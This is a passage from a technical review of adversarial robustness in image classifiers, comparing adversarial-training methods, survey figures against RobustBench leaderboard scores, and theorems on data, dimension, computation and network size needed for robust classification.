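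A sceptic could object that adversarial training survived partly because it is easy to test. It produces an ordinary network, on which plain PGD works well, so the first measurements of its robustness were almost correct and later attacks lowered them only slightly. A complicated defence is first reported with an inflated figure, and then looks broken when stronger attacks lower it, even if it provides some real protection. The pixel-dropping method may be an example. Its underlying classifier, which had not been trained on adversarial examples, still kept about 10% accuracy under direct attack, which Tramèr and colleagues called remarkable. Simplicity also helped them test the detectors with adversarial training. They thought their attack was close to the best possible, partly because the defence was simple and partly because more steps and restarts lowered accuracy by only one further percentage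 point.

The objection explains why the figures for adversarial training hardly moved, but not why they are well above zero. A network with standard training is just as easy to test, but PGD reduces its accuracy to a few percent.

Adversarial training can also leave gradients hard to use. Talluri reports that in 2025 Li and colleagues found gradient masking in TRADES, a popular variant whose loss has separate terms for clean and attacked images. The masking appeared only with certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight on the attacked-image term. The TRADES network that Croce and Hein tested lost only 3.4 points, so the variant can work as claimed, but each newly trained network needs its own test.

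## What surveys and leaderboards show about the field in 2021 and since

By 2021 researchers had proposed dozens of changes to adversarial training and claimed higher robust accuracy for most of them. Surveys sort these proposals by idea but mostly repeat the accuracy figures from the original papers. Leaderboards run one standard attack on every network, so their scores are comparable, but they leave out defences that the attack cannot test fairly.

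### Seven families of methods

Bai and colleagues summarised 33 published results in one table. One row is Mądry and colleagues' method, which serves as the benchmark. The other 32 fall into seven families:

| Family | Change to the training loop | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Regularization | Adds a term to the loss, such as a penalty when the outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy differ | 5 |
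| Curriculum | Starts with weak attacks and strengthens them as the network improves, or stops each attack soon after it succeeds | 3 |
| Ensemble | Computes adversarial examples on several networks, or trains several networks to make different errors | 3 |
| Adaptive budget | Gives each training image its own ε | 3 |
| Extra unlabelled data | Adds images without labels and trains the network to give the same answer before and after an attack | 4 |
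| Efficient training | Replaces the multi-step attack with a cheaper one | 9 |
| Other variants | Changes the training objective, the labels or a component of the network | 5 |

The largest family of methods is designed mainly to shorten training, because ordinary adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training. Free adversarial training, for example, uses each gradient computation to update both the image and the weights.

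Only two of the 32 methods clearly act on intermediate features. Mao and colleagues (2019) added a loss that pulls the features of an attacked image towards those of its true class and away from those of other classes. Zhang and Wang (2019) changed the attack so that it pushes the features of a whole batch of images away from those of the clean batch. Three borderline methods would bring the total to five. One matches the final class scores of clean and attacked images, one rescales the last features before classification, and one treats clean and attacked images as two domains to align. The table is a selection, so the share is only a rough guide to the field. The min-max formula may partly explain the small share, since it contains the image, the weights and the final loss but no intermediate layer, and most of the variants adjust something already in the formula.

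*Adversarial Training*, a 2024 survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, sorts methods by whether they change the data, the network or the training configuration. Extra data was one small family in 2021 but is a main branch in this survey, and it includes images made by diffusion models. Methods that act on features still have no branch of their own and appear as sub-items under data and loss functions.

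### Why the survey's accuracy figures are not a ranking

The 33 accuracy figures in Bai and colleagues' table come from five datasets, perturbation budgets between 0.005 and 0.3, and attacks that range from a single FGSM step to 1,000 steps of PGD. Only four rows share the same dataset, budget, attack and type of network. At least one row is almost certainly wrong. It lists 50.40% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 0.3, although the best ImageNet networks of 2021 had less than 40% accuracy under attack at a budget about nineteen times smaller.

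RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has retested many of the same methods with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation limit of 8/255 or very close to it. In the table below, C&W is an attack devised by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

| Method | Attack in the survey | Survey's figure | AutoAttack or best later attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | C&W, 10 steps, 0.031 | 84.03% | 53.08% |
| Extra unlabelled data (Carmon and colleagues) | PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 63.10% | 59.53% |
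| Hypersphere embedding | PGD, 500 steps, 8/255 | 60.75% | 53.74% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | C&W, 200 steps, 4/255 | 60.30% | 29.35% |
| Feature loss (Mao and colleagues) | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 50.03% | 47.41% |
| Free adversarial training | PGD, 100 steps, 8/255 | 46.19% | 41.47% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | 45.80% | 44.04% |

Bilateral adversarial training falls from fourth place in the survey to last on the leaderboard, partly because the leaderboard's perturbation budget is twice as large. Mądry and colleagues' method rises from last to fifth. The survey's figure for TRADES is almost the same as the network's clean accuracy on the leaderboard, 84.92%, so the attack used for that figure can hardly have lowered the network's accuracy. The two columns do not always refer to the same network, so small differences between them mean little.

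Zhang and Wang's feature-based attack is another example. The survey lists their method at 47.20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255. The highest accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard is 42.66%, from a much larger network trained with 50 million generated images. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Wang's network has 36.64% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is lower than that of Mądry and colleagues' network.

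### The problems Bai and colleagues left open

Bai and colleagues described three ways adversarially trained networks generalise badly. The networks lose accuracy on clean images. They also do much worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images, and most of the usual remedies for overfitting help little. Finally, training against one kind of perturbation protects poorly against others, a problem researchers had studied only occasionally.

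Bai and colleagues also noted that low loss under PGD during training does not guarantee robustness. They called for better ways to solve the min-max problem and for new methods other than adversarial training, partly because many improvements to adversarial training had turned out smaller than claimed. Basic settings such as the training schedule and the stopping time explained much of the gain. They also cited evidence that images of different classes in common datasets lie further apart than the attacker can move them. A classifier that is both accurate and robust should therefore exist, even if adversarial training fails to find it.

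Three years later, Zhao and colleagues still listed lost clean accuracy and training time among the four main challenges. The other two were the sudden collapse of one-step training and unfairness, meaning that robustness varies between classes or groups.

### The leaderboard's entry rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explained how they set up the leaderboard. They wanted one automatic test that would be reliable for every entry, and decided that this required limits on which defences could enter. A network must meet three conditions:

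- Its gradients with respect to the input must not be zero in general. This excludes defences that round the input to a few levels.
- It must give the same output every time for the same image. EOT can fall short against random defences, and robust accuracy itself needs a different definition if the answer changes between runs.
- It must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies, because computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or expensive.

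These rules would exclude at least five of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined in 2018, including thermometer encoding, random resizing and Defense-GAN. They also exclude purification with diffusion models, because it is random. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that the rules could bias the leaderboard and said they would relax them if reliable standard tests for the excluded defences appeared. They considered accurate scores more important than accepting every kind of defence. According to the RobustBench website, networks with proven guarantees may also enter.

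Each entry needs a public paper, and its creators must share the trained weights with the maintainers, who run AutoAttack themselves. The maintainers also accept results from other attacks and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. AutoAttack prints a warning if its black-box part lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box parts, since this suggests gradient masking. The rule came from the k-Winners-Take-All network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after thirty restarts of the black-box attack.

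The perturbation budgets are fixed at 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks and 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks on the two CIFAR datasets, and at 4/255 for ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. In 2021 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks had 63 entries, and the ImageNet one had six.

### Scores in 2021 and since

In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 network, trained with extra images, kept 66.56% accuracy under attack. The best network trained without extra real images used 100 million generated ones and kept 66.10%. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, has a copy of the project's documentation with scores for four of its tests. In the table below, the 2021 column gives the highest score for a paper from that year or earlier.

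| Test | Best by 2021 | Best listed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.56% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 82.32% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 36.88% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 38.14% | 59.68% |

Progress on CIFAR-10 has slowed. The best ℓ∞ score rose by 22.5 points between Mądry and colleagues' network and the 2021 leader, but by only 7.2 points after that. The current leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), in which Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues described the problem as still unsolved. The ImageNet score rose by 21.5 points after 2021, but from a much lower starting point.

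Another network briefly had a higher score on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse, which damps small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network, kept 75.28% under AutoAttack. A later attack used BPDA, the 2018 technique for getting past steps with unhelpful gradients, and reduced this to 73.10%. MeanSparse had been added to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which keeps 73.71% without it. The same thing happened on other networks:

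| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, lowest known |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues | 42.66% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, Liu and colleagues | 59.56% | 58.92% |

All these figures are upper limits, so they do not prove that MeanSparse does harm, but they no longer show any benefit. Something similar happened to an earlier entry, which added a block based on differential equations to the leading network of 2021 and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples computed on the original network then reduced this to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

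The CIFAR-10 leaderboard has no entry dated after 2024, and when Ecosyste.ms checked the project's code in August 2025, it had last changed on 31 March of that year. The leaderboard is still the most widely used benchmark of its kind, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), but it omits some higher reported results. For ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11 points above the leaderboard's best entry, for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. The method is ordinary adversarial training on a much larger scale.

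A newer claim for CIFAR-10 is harder to judge. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, changed the last step of Bartoldson and colleagues' network so that it compares an image's features with typical features for each class, computed partly from the other images in the same batch. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Wang acknowledged that the design makes standard gradient attacks ineffective, and so tested it with adversarial examples computed on two stand-in networks, followed by a black-box attack. The unmodified network kept slightly more accuracy under this test than under AutoAttack, so the test is not stronger in general. MeanSparse lost its lead once a better attack was available, and its accuracy fell by about as much as Wang's 2.3-point gain. Habibi and colleagues' oscillator network lost a similar lead under transferred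 examples.

### How much the dominance of adversarial training proves

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks lists 98 defended networks. Judging by their titles and notes, roughly nine in ten use adversarial training or build on a network that did. The clearest exceptions are near the bottom. A method that makes the loss surface less curved has 38.50% accuracy under attack, and a network with provable guarantees has 32.64%. The last four defended entries, which instead shape the network's gradients or internal features, have 1.35% or less.

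Adversarial training dominates the leaderboard partly because the entry rules allow the ordinary networks it produces and exclude many of its rivals. The leaderboard therefore cannot show that adversarial training is better than purification or randomised defences. The evidence for that comes from the adaptive attacks described earlier, which broke or weakened most of the excluded designs. The comparison is fairer among the permitted defences, where adversarial training does clearly better than the few alternatives.

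A network's leaderboard rank also depends on the resources used to train it. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* observes that the best networks are often very large ones that industrial laboratories trained with big computing budgets. A clever method tested on a small network can therefore rank below a plain method tested on a large one.

A single budget also favours some training goals over others. MMA training, one of the adaptive-budget methods in Bai and colleagues' survey, tries to maximise each image's distance from the boundary between classes instead of protecting all images up to the same distance. It scores 41.44% at 8/255, less than Mądry and colleagues' network, but that score does not show how the two compare at half or twice the budget. Croce and colleagues warned readers to consider such differences in aim, and added that a good score does not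 make a network safe to deploy.

### Attacks that the network did not train on

Croce and colleagues deliberately tested each network with the kind of perturbation used to train it. This makes the comparison fair, but the main scores don't measure robustness to other kinds. Bai and colleagues reported that an attacker can easily defeat an adversarially trained network by switching to another norm or a larger budget. They also wrote that simply mixing several norms in training had not solved the problem, although more careful ways of combining them were under study.

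Zhao and colleagues collected results for ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks and then tested in three norms. The ℓ1 norm, which the leaderboard does not use, is the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes, so it allows large changes to a few pixels. These are some of the results:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 | 35.5% | 18.2% | 3.9% |
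| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 69 | 38.1% | 22.1% | 4.5% |
| ViT-S | 22 | 36.6% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 44.4% | 45.3% | 21.8% |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 48.9% | 39.5% | 14.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem | 198 | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 1,013 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

A network's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is a poor guide to its accuracy under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. Wide-ResNet-50-2 and ViT-S are almost equal in ℓ∞, but ViT-S, with a third as many parameters, has nearly twice the accuracy in ℓ2 and almost five times the accuracy in ℓ1. RobArch-L beats both ViT-S and ConvNeXt-T in ℓ∞ but loses to both in the other two norms. A leaderboard based only on ℓ∞ would therefore rank these networks wrongly for attacks in the other norms.

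The network's design seems to matter. ViT-S is a transformer, which splits the image into patches and compares them, while ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network, so the advantage is not limited to transformers. The networks also trained for different lengths of time and against different numbers of attack steps, and the effects of these differences cannot be separated using the table alone.

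Scale also seems to help. The largest network, ViT-g/14 from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, improved on the previous best results for networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks by about 14 points in ℓ2 and 13 in ℓ1, compared with about 11 in ℓ∞. But its ℓ1 accuracy is still 24 points below its ℓ∞ accuracy. It also had more parameters and far more training images than most of the other networks, so the result does not show which of these helped.

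Croce and colleagues also looked at whether adversarial robustness carries over to changes that aren't designed to fool a network, such as noise and blur. On CIFAR-10, networks with higher robust accuracy tended to do better on images changed in these ways. OODRobustBench, a later benchmark that tests 706 networks on unfamiliar data and unfamiliar attacks, criticises this analysis as too narrow because it covered only 39 networks of two closely related designs and three changes to the data.

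The project's ImageNet scores support the criticism. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the leading ℓ∞ network of 2021 is 82.82% accurate, compared with 73.46% for a network with standard training. But on corrupted ImageNet photographs, the adversarially trained Wide-ResNet-50-2 is 36.09% accurate, compared with 39.48% for a ResNet-50 with standard training. Both ImageNet networks keep about half of their clean accuracy, so the adversarially trained one does worse mainly because its clean accuracy was lower.

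## Proofs about why robust classification is hard

Leaderboard scores show how robust today's networks are, but not whether a better method would do much better. Theorems can cover every possible defence at once, though only for data that meets their assumptions. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) listed four possible reasons why all known classifiers were vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist, it may take too much data to identify or too much computation to find, or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Later work added the possibility that the networks are too small. Below, d is the number of input values and n is the number of training examples.

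### The number of training examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one. Their main model has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each class is a cloud of points, one centred at a vector θ and the other at −θ. An example with label y is

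x = yθ + σ · (Gaussian noise in every coordinate)

The vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ can be as large as a small constant times the fourth root of d.

Suppose d is 3,072, as on CIFAR-10, and σ is 3.7. The noise hides the signal in any one coordinate. Yet a learner with a single example can use w = yx as its weights and label each new point by the sign of its dot product with w. The signal adds up to about 3,072 over all the coordinates, while the noise partly cancels and has a standard deviation of about 800, so the classifier is wrong on roughly one point in 10,000. Schmidt and colleagues proved in general that one example is enough, with high probability, for an error of at most 1%.

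An ℓ∞ attacker can lower this score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as with any linear model. Noise from the single training example makes the weights about three times as large as the coordinates of θ, so their absolute values sum to about 9,400. With ε = 0.25, the attack removes about 2,400 of the 3,072 points of signal, and the classifier mislabels nearly one input in five. If the learner averages 55 examples, most of the noise in the weights cancels and the sum falls to about 3,100. The same attack then removes fewer than 800 points and almost never succeeds.

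For budgets ε between ¼d^(−1/4) and ¼, Schmidt and colleagues proved that a constant times ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of 1%. They also proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error of almost 50%, no better than giving every input the same label. For a fixed ε, the number of examples needed therefore grows roughly with √d, which is about 55 when d is 3,072. The theorems leave their constants unspecified, so 55 indicates only the scale of the gap.

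The proof of the lower limit treats θ as random and works out its distribution given the examples. The learner's best prediction is then that new +1 points form a Gaussian cloud around some estimate z, and new −1 points an identical cloud around −z. With few examples, every coordinate of z is close to zero. If none is more than ε from zero, the attacker can subtract z from every +1 point and add it to every −1 point. Both clouds then have the same centre, and no classifier can tell them apart. The same perturbation works on every example of a class and against every learning algorithm, so even this simple model has adversarial examples that transfer between classifiers.

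In the same paper's second model, each coordinate is either +1 or −1 and agrees with its class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each coordinate to +1 or −1 before classifying undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Adding a rounding layer to MNIST networks greatly reduced the number of examples they needed, as the theory predicts for nearly black-and-white images. It made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, which also fits the theory.

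Later theorems extended the √d gap. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) notes that Bhagoji and colleagues generalized it to other norms. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) found it in simplified transformers that learn a task from labelled demonstrations in their input, without changing their weights. One demonstration is enough to come close to the lowest possible clean error, but it takes on the order of √d demonstrations to come close to the lowest possible robust error.

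Other results weaken the conclusion, because the extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split the robust error into ordinary mistakes and predictions that change under perturbation. A learner can reduce the second part without labels. According to *Robust Alignment* (2026), a learner in the Gaussian model can reach a robust error of 1% with a single labelled example and enough unlabelled ones.

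Schmidt and colleagues had also asked whether robustness requires more examples when the learner must handle any data distribution, not just a particular one. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proved that robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples in this worst case. This is compatible with the √d gap, which appears when the clean problem is unusually easy. For a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs, the worst distribution already requires thousands of examples without any attacker, so robustness may not increase that number much.

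Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons why their lower bound might not apply to real images. The noise could be smaller relative to the signal than in their model. The bound also holds only for algorithms that must work for most values of θ, so an algorithm that uses prior knowledge about images could need fewer examples. Convolutional layers build in some knowledge of this kind, and so does regularisation, which favours some weights over others. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues found that when data is scarce, the choice of regularisation matters more as perturbations grow.

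### High dimension and concentration

Some theorems hold no matter how much data the learner has. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many high-dimensional spaces almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, first proved this for images that lie on a sphere of radius 1. Take any classifier and any class to which it assigns at most half of the sphere. Let V be the highest density of that class, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. Then the share of the class's points that the classifier either mislabels or could be made to mislabel by a move of length ε is at least

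1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

The proof starts with the region that the classifier assigns to all other labels, which covers at least half the sphere. By an isoperimetric inequality, which limits how small the boundary of a set of a given size can be, the points within ε of this region cover at least as much of the sphere as the points within ε of a half sphere. In high dimensions, that is nearly the whole sphere. If d is 3,072 and two classes are each spread evenly over half the sphere, a move of 0.05 is enough to reach this region from at least 97% of the points, whatever shape the boundary has.

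In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved that if the space is concentrated and a classifier is wrong on some fixed share of inputs, more than half of all inputs lie close to a mistake. Roughly doubling the distance covers almost all the rest. For example, if test points are spread evenly over a 3,072-dimensional unit sphere, a classifier that is wrong on 1% of them has a mistake within 0.052 of more than half of them and within 0.104 of at least 99%. The theorem covers many spaces, including Gaussian data, cubes and any data whose coordinates are independent. For independent coordinates, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) showed that an attacker can also find these nearby mistakes in a reasonable time.

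Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in a cube, and there the guarantee depends much more on the norm. Shafahi and colleagues' bound for the cube is

1 − U · T(a + √(2π) · ε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, T(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z, and a is chosen so that T(a) equals the share of the cube that the classifier assigns to the class. Suppose ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly. With the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, at least 94% of images are misclassified or vulnerable. With the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this lower bound falls to about 13%.

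Shafahi and colleagues found that their cube theorem's weakness in the ℓ∞ norm is largely real, not just a fault of their proof. If two classes differ only in whether one particular pixel is brighter than half, a classifier can look at that pixel alone. An ℓ∞ attacker can fool it only on images where the pixel is already within 8/255 of the threshold. The theorem therefore gives little information about the setting that most defence papers use.

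A larger difficulty is that real images do not fill the cube. If a class uses only half the range of each pixel value, its density U is 2³⁰⁷², and the bound guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 25 in the ℓ2 norm, fifty times the usual budget. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) made the related objection that the natural images of a class may be a tiny part of the region that a network assigns to it. If they lie far from the boundary, it does not matter that most other points in the region are near it.

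Shafahi and colleagues tested the role of dimension by enlarging MNIST, replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the ℓ2 length of each image. They proved that it also doubles the perturbation needed to defeat every possible classifier, so extra dimensions alone do not make a problem harder. They then compared MNIST at 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 inputs) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 inputs). CIFAR-10 networks were much more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. They attributed this to CIFAR-10 images being more varied and less concentrated, although the two datasets differ in many other ways. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the norm and the strength of the attacker.

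Nobody has settled whether natural images meet the proofs' assumptions. Mahloujifar and colleagues left the question for future work, and *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) still treats it as open. That paper cites a proof that adversarial examples are avoidable if each class occupies a sufficiently small region. Bai and colleagues cited evidence on the distance between classes that also suggests adversarial examples may be avoidable. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) applies concentration to networks with random weights, so its result covers networks before training.

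### Computation

Even if a robust classifier exists and the data is sufficient to identify it, finding it could take too long. Bubeck and colleagues proved that this can happen. They constructed a classification task with three properties:

- A simple linear classifier separates the classes, and an algorithm can find it quickly.
- A robust classifier exists, and a number of examples proportional to d is enough to identify it.
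- Any algorithm of a very common type needs exponentially many steps to find a robust classifier.

The second property follows from a general argument. If a learner has a list of candidate classifiers and one of them is robust, it can measure each candidate's robust error on the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so d examples can be enough for a list of about 2^d. But checking every candidate then takes time exponential in d. The same argument limits how much of the difficulty can be due to a lack of data. In Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian model, it shows that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to find a robust classifier.

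The hard part of the construction uses two distributions on a line. Each has a row of narrow peaks that fall between the other's peaks, so the two hardly overlap, but their mean, variance and many higher moments match those of an ordinary Gaussian. Bubeck and colleagues chose a few hidden directions in d-dimensional space. Along these directions, one class follows the first distribution and the other follows the second. In every other direction, both classes are Gaussian noise. Someone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes by a wide margin, but the data looks like noise to anyone else.

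The last step of the construction adds one more coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. On clean data, a learner can classify almost perfectly by reading only this coordinate. An attacker with a budget above ρ can switch it from one value to the other, so the learner must then find the hidden directions.

The proof of hardness applies to statistical-query algorithms, which learn from queries that return averages over the data, with a small error, rather than single examples. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, works this way. Each query can rule out only a tiny share of the possible hidden directions, so the algorithm needs exponentially many queries even if the answers are extremely precise. The proof does not cover methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, though Bubeck and colleagues believed the task is hard for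 them too.

Bubeck and colleagues called extending their result to natural data the most important open question, and a challenging one, because no one agrees on what a natural distribution of images is. The difficulty of robust learning depends heavily on the distribution. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives an algorithm that learns robust classifiers when the inputs are truly Gaussian. It covers classes whose boundary is not too large, meaning that a random point lies within r of the boundary with probability at most K times r. For fixed K and accuracy, its running time is polynomial in d and not far above that of the best-known method without robustness. Bubeck and colleagues' data matches a Gaussian only in its averages, and that small difference makes the problem intractable.

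The new algorithm is a theoretical result, not a practical defence. Its running time is d raised to an exponent of about K²/τ⁴, where τ is the allowed excess error. With K = 1 and τ = 0.1, the exponent is about 10,000, compared with about 100 for the method without robustness.

### The size of the network

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a network needs in order to fit its training data smoothly. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot change its answer much under a small perturbation. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

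- The inputs are concentrated in the sense above, or come from a mixture of concentrated groups.
- The network's output changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The labels contain some noise, so that no function of the input can predict them perfectly.

Let p be the number of parameters and σ² now the variance of the label noise. If a network's average squared error on the training data is lower than σ² by a margin η, then, up to logarithmic factors,

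Lipschitz constant ≥ (η/σ) · √(nd/p)

Fitting n examples in d dimensions takes about n parameters, but a network with only that many has a Lipschitz constant of at least order √d. Keeping the Lipschitz constant from growing with d takes about nd parameters. A network of that size can do this by placing a small smooth bump around each training example, so the theorem's lower bound on the number of parameters is nearly tight.

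The proof starts with one function with Lipschitz constant L and random labels of +1 and −1. Because the inputs are concentrated, the function's values stay close to their average on almost all inputs. The function therefore cannot often be near both +1 and −1, and it is near the rarer of the two with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). The probability that it fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a fair chance of fitting the data.

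Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with Mądry and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, but stressed that the comparison was speculative. MNIST has 60,000 training images (n), which vary in far fewer independent ways than their 784 pixels allow. If the effective dimension (d) is between 15 and 150, the law gives n times d, or about one million to ten million, as the number of parameters needed for robustness. In the experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about three million. The law is therefore roughly right, and much closer than the old rule of one parameter per example.

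Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust network for ImageNet would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the largest robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They used the full collection of 14 million images. The usual version has about a tenth as many, which lowers the estimate to between 1 and 10 billion. The billion-parameter network in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* falls within that range, but it trained on about a billion images. Multiplying that number of images by an effective dimension of 1,000 gives a trillion parameters, a thousand times the network's actual size. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to a network that fits its training data more closely than the noise allows. A network trained on so many images may never fit them that closely. Bubeck and Sellke noted that stopping training early could also avoid the law.

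The law also sets only a minimum size, and a network can meet it and still not be robust. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) cites a type of model that stays vulnerable at every size. The law concerns training error and the ℓ2 norm, while the leaderboards mostly measure test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between training error, smoothness and robust test accuracy an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) is one attempt to establish that link.

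Recent work has clarified which assumptions the law needs. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved an earlier conjecture, up to one logarithmic factor, for piecewise-linear two-layer networks with weights of any size. Such a network needs about one neuron per training example to fit noisy labels smoothly. For three-layer networks, the law does require a limit on the weights, because Bubeck and Sellke had found networks with huge weights that violate it. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extended the law from regression to classification, which also requires about n times d parameters.

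The factor d, however, comes from the concentration assumption. Peter reports that for data that is merely bounded, the known lower limit on the Lipschitz constant falls from √(nd/p) to √(n/p). For data with a weaker form of concentration, Peter finds that the original law holds as long as the number of parameters, times a logarithm, is at most 61 times the number of examples. Beyond that point the law weakens, and a smooth fit requires only about n√d parameters instead of about nd. On CIFAR-10, if every pixel counts as a dimension, the requirement drops from about 150 million parameters to about 3 million, leaving out constants and logarithms. Nobody knows how concentrated natural images are, so the law has the same unsolved problem as the theorems about dimension.

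### Which theorems bear on natural images

For natural images, the claim that no robust classifier exists has the least support. People recognise photographs despite perturbations that make networks misclassify them, as Bubeck and colleagues pointed out, though people also make some errors. Schmidt and colleagues raised the same objection to an impossibility proof by Fawzi and colleagues, which assumes that a smooth function generates images from Gaussian noise. The proof's limits on robustness would apply to human vision too, so it cannot explain why networks do so much worse than people.

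The theorems about how much data robust classification needs fit the experiments best. Schmidt and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD until it classified nearly all attacked training images correctly, but its accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%. If the network could not represent a robust classifier, or if PGD training could not fit attacked images, accuracy on the attacked training images should have been low too. On MNIST, the two figures were both around 90%. They also trained on subsets of SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

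This evidence does not rule out a computational obstacle. In Bubeck and colleagues' task, the hard part is finding a classifier that stays robust on new data, and a large network might fit every attacked training example and still not find one. The evidence also doesn't show how many images would be enough, since the √d rule comes from Gaussian clouds. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proved that adding data can even widen the gap between robust and ordinary models, and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that it can lower a robust model's accuracy on clean images.

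## Training experiments on what raises robust accuracy

From 2019 on, several groups looked for ways to narrow the gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. They changed one factor at a time in a fixed training setup. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

### Robust overfitting

*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) repeated Mądry and colleagues' experiment and measured accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack throughout training. Training lasted for 200 passes through the data, and the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, dropped after 100 and 150 passes. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop and fell to 48.6% by the end, although the loss on attacked training images kept falling. In standard training, by contrast,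 a network can usually train until it fits every example without losing test accuracy.

Rice and colleagues named this decline robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
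| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The ImageNet experiment started from a network that another team had published and trained it further. Lowering the learning rate more gradually made the decline in robust accuracy smoother but did not prevent it, and the peak was lower. Larger networks reached a higher peak but still lost robust accuracy afterwards.

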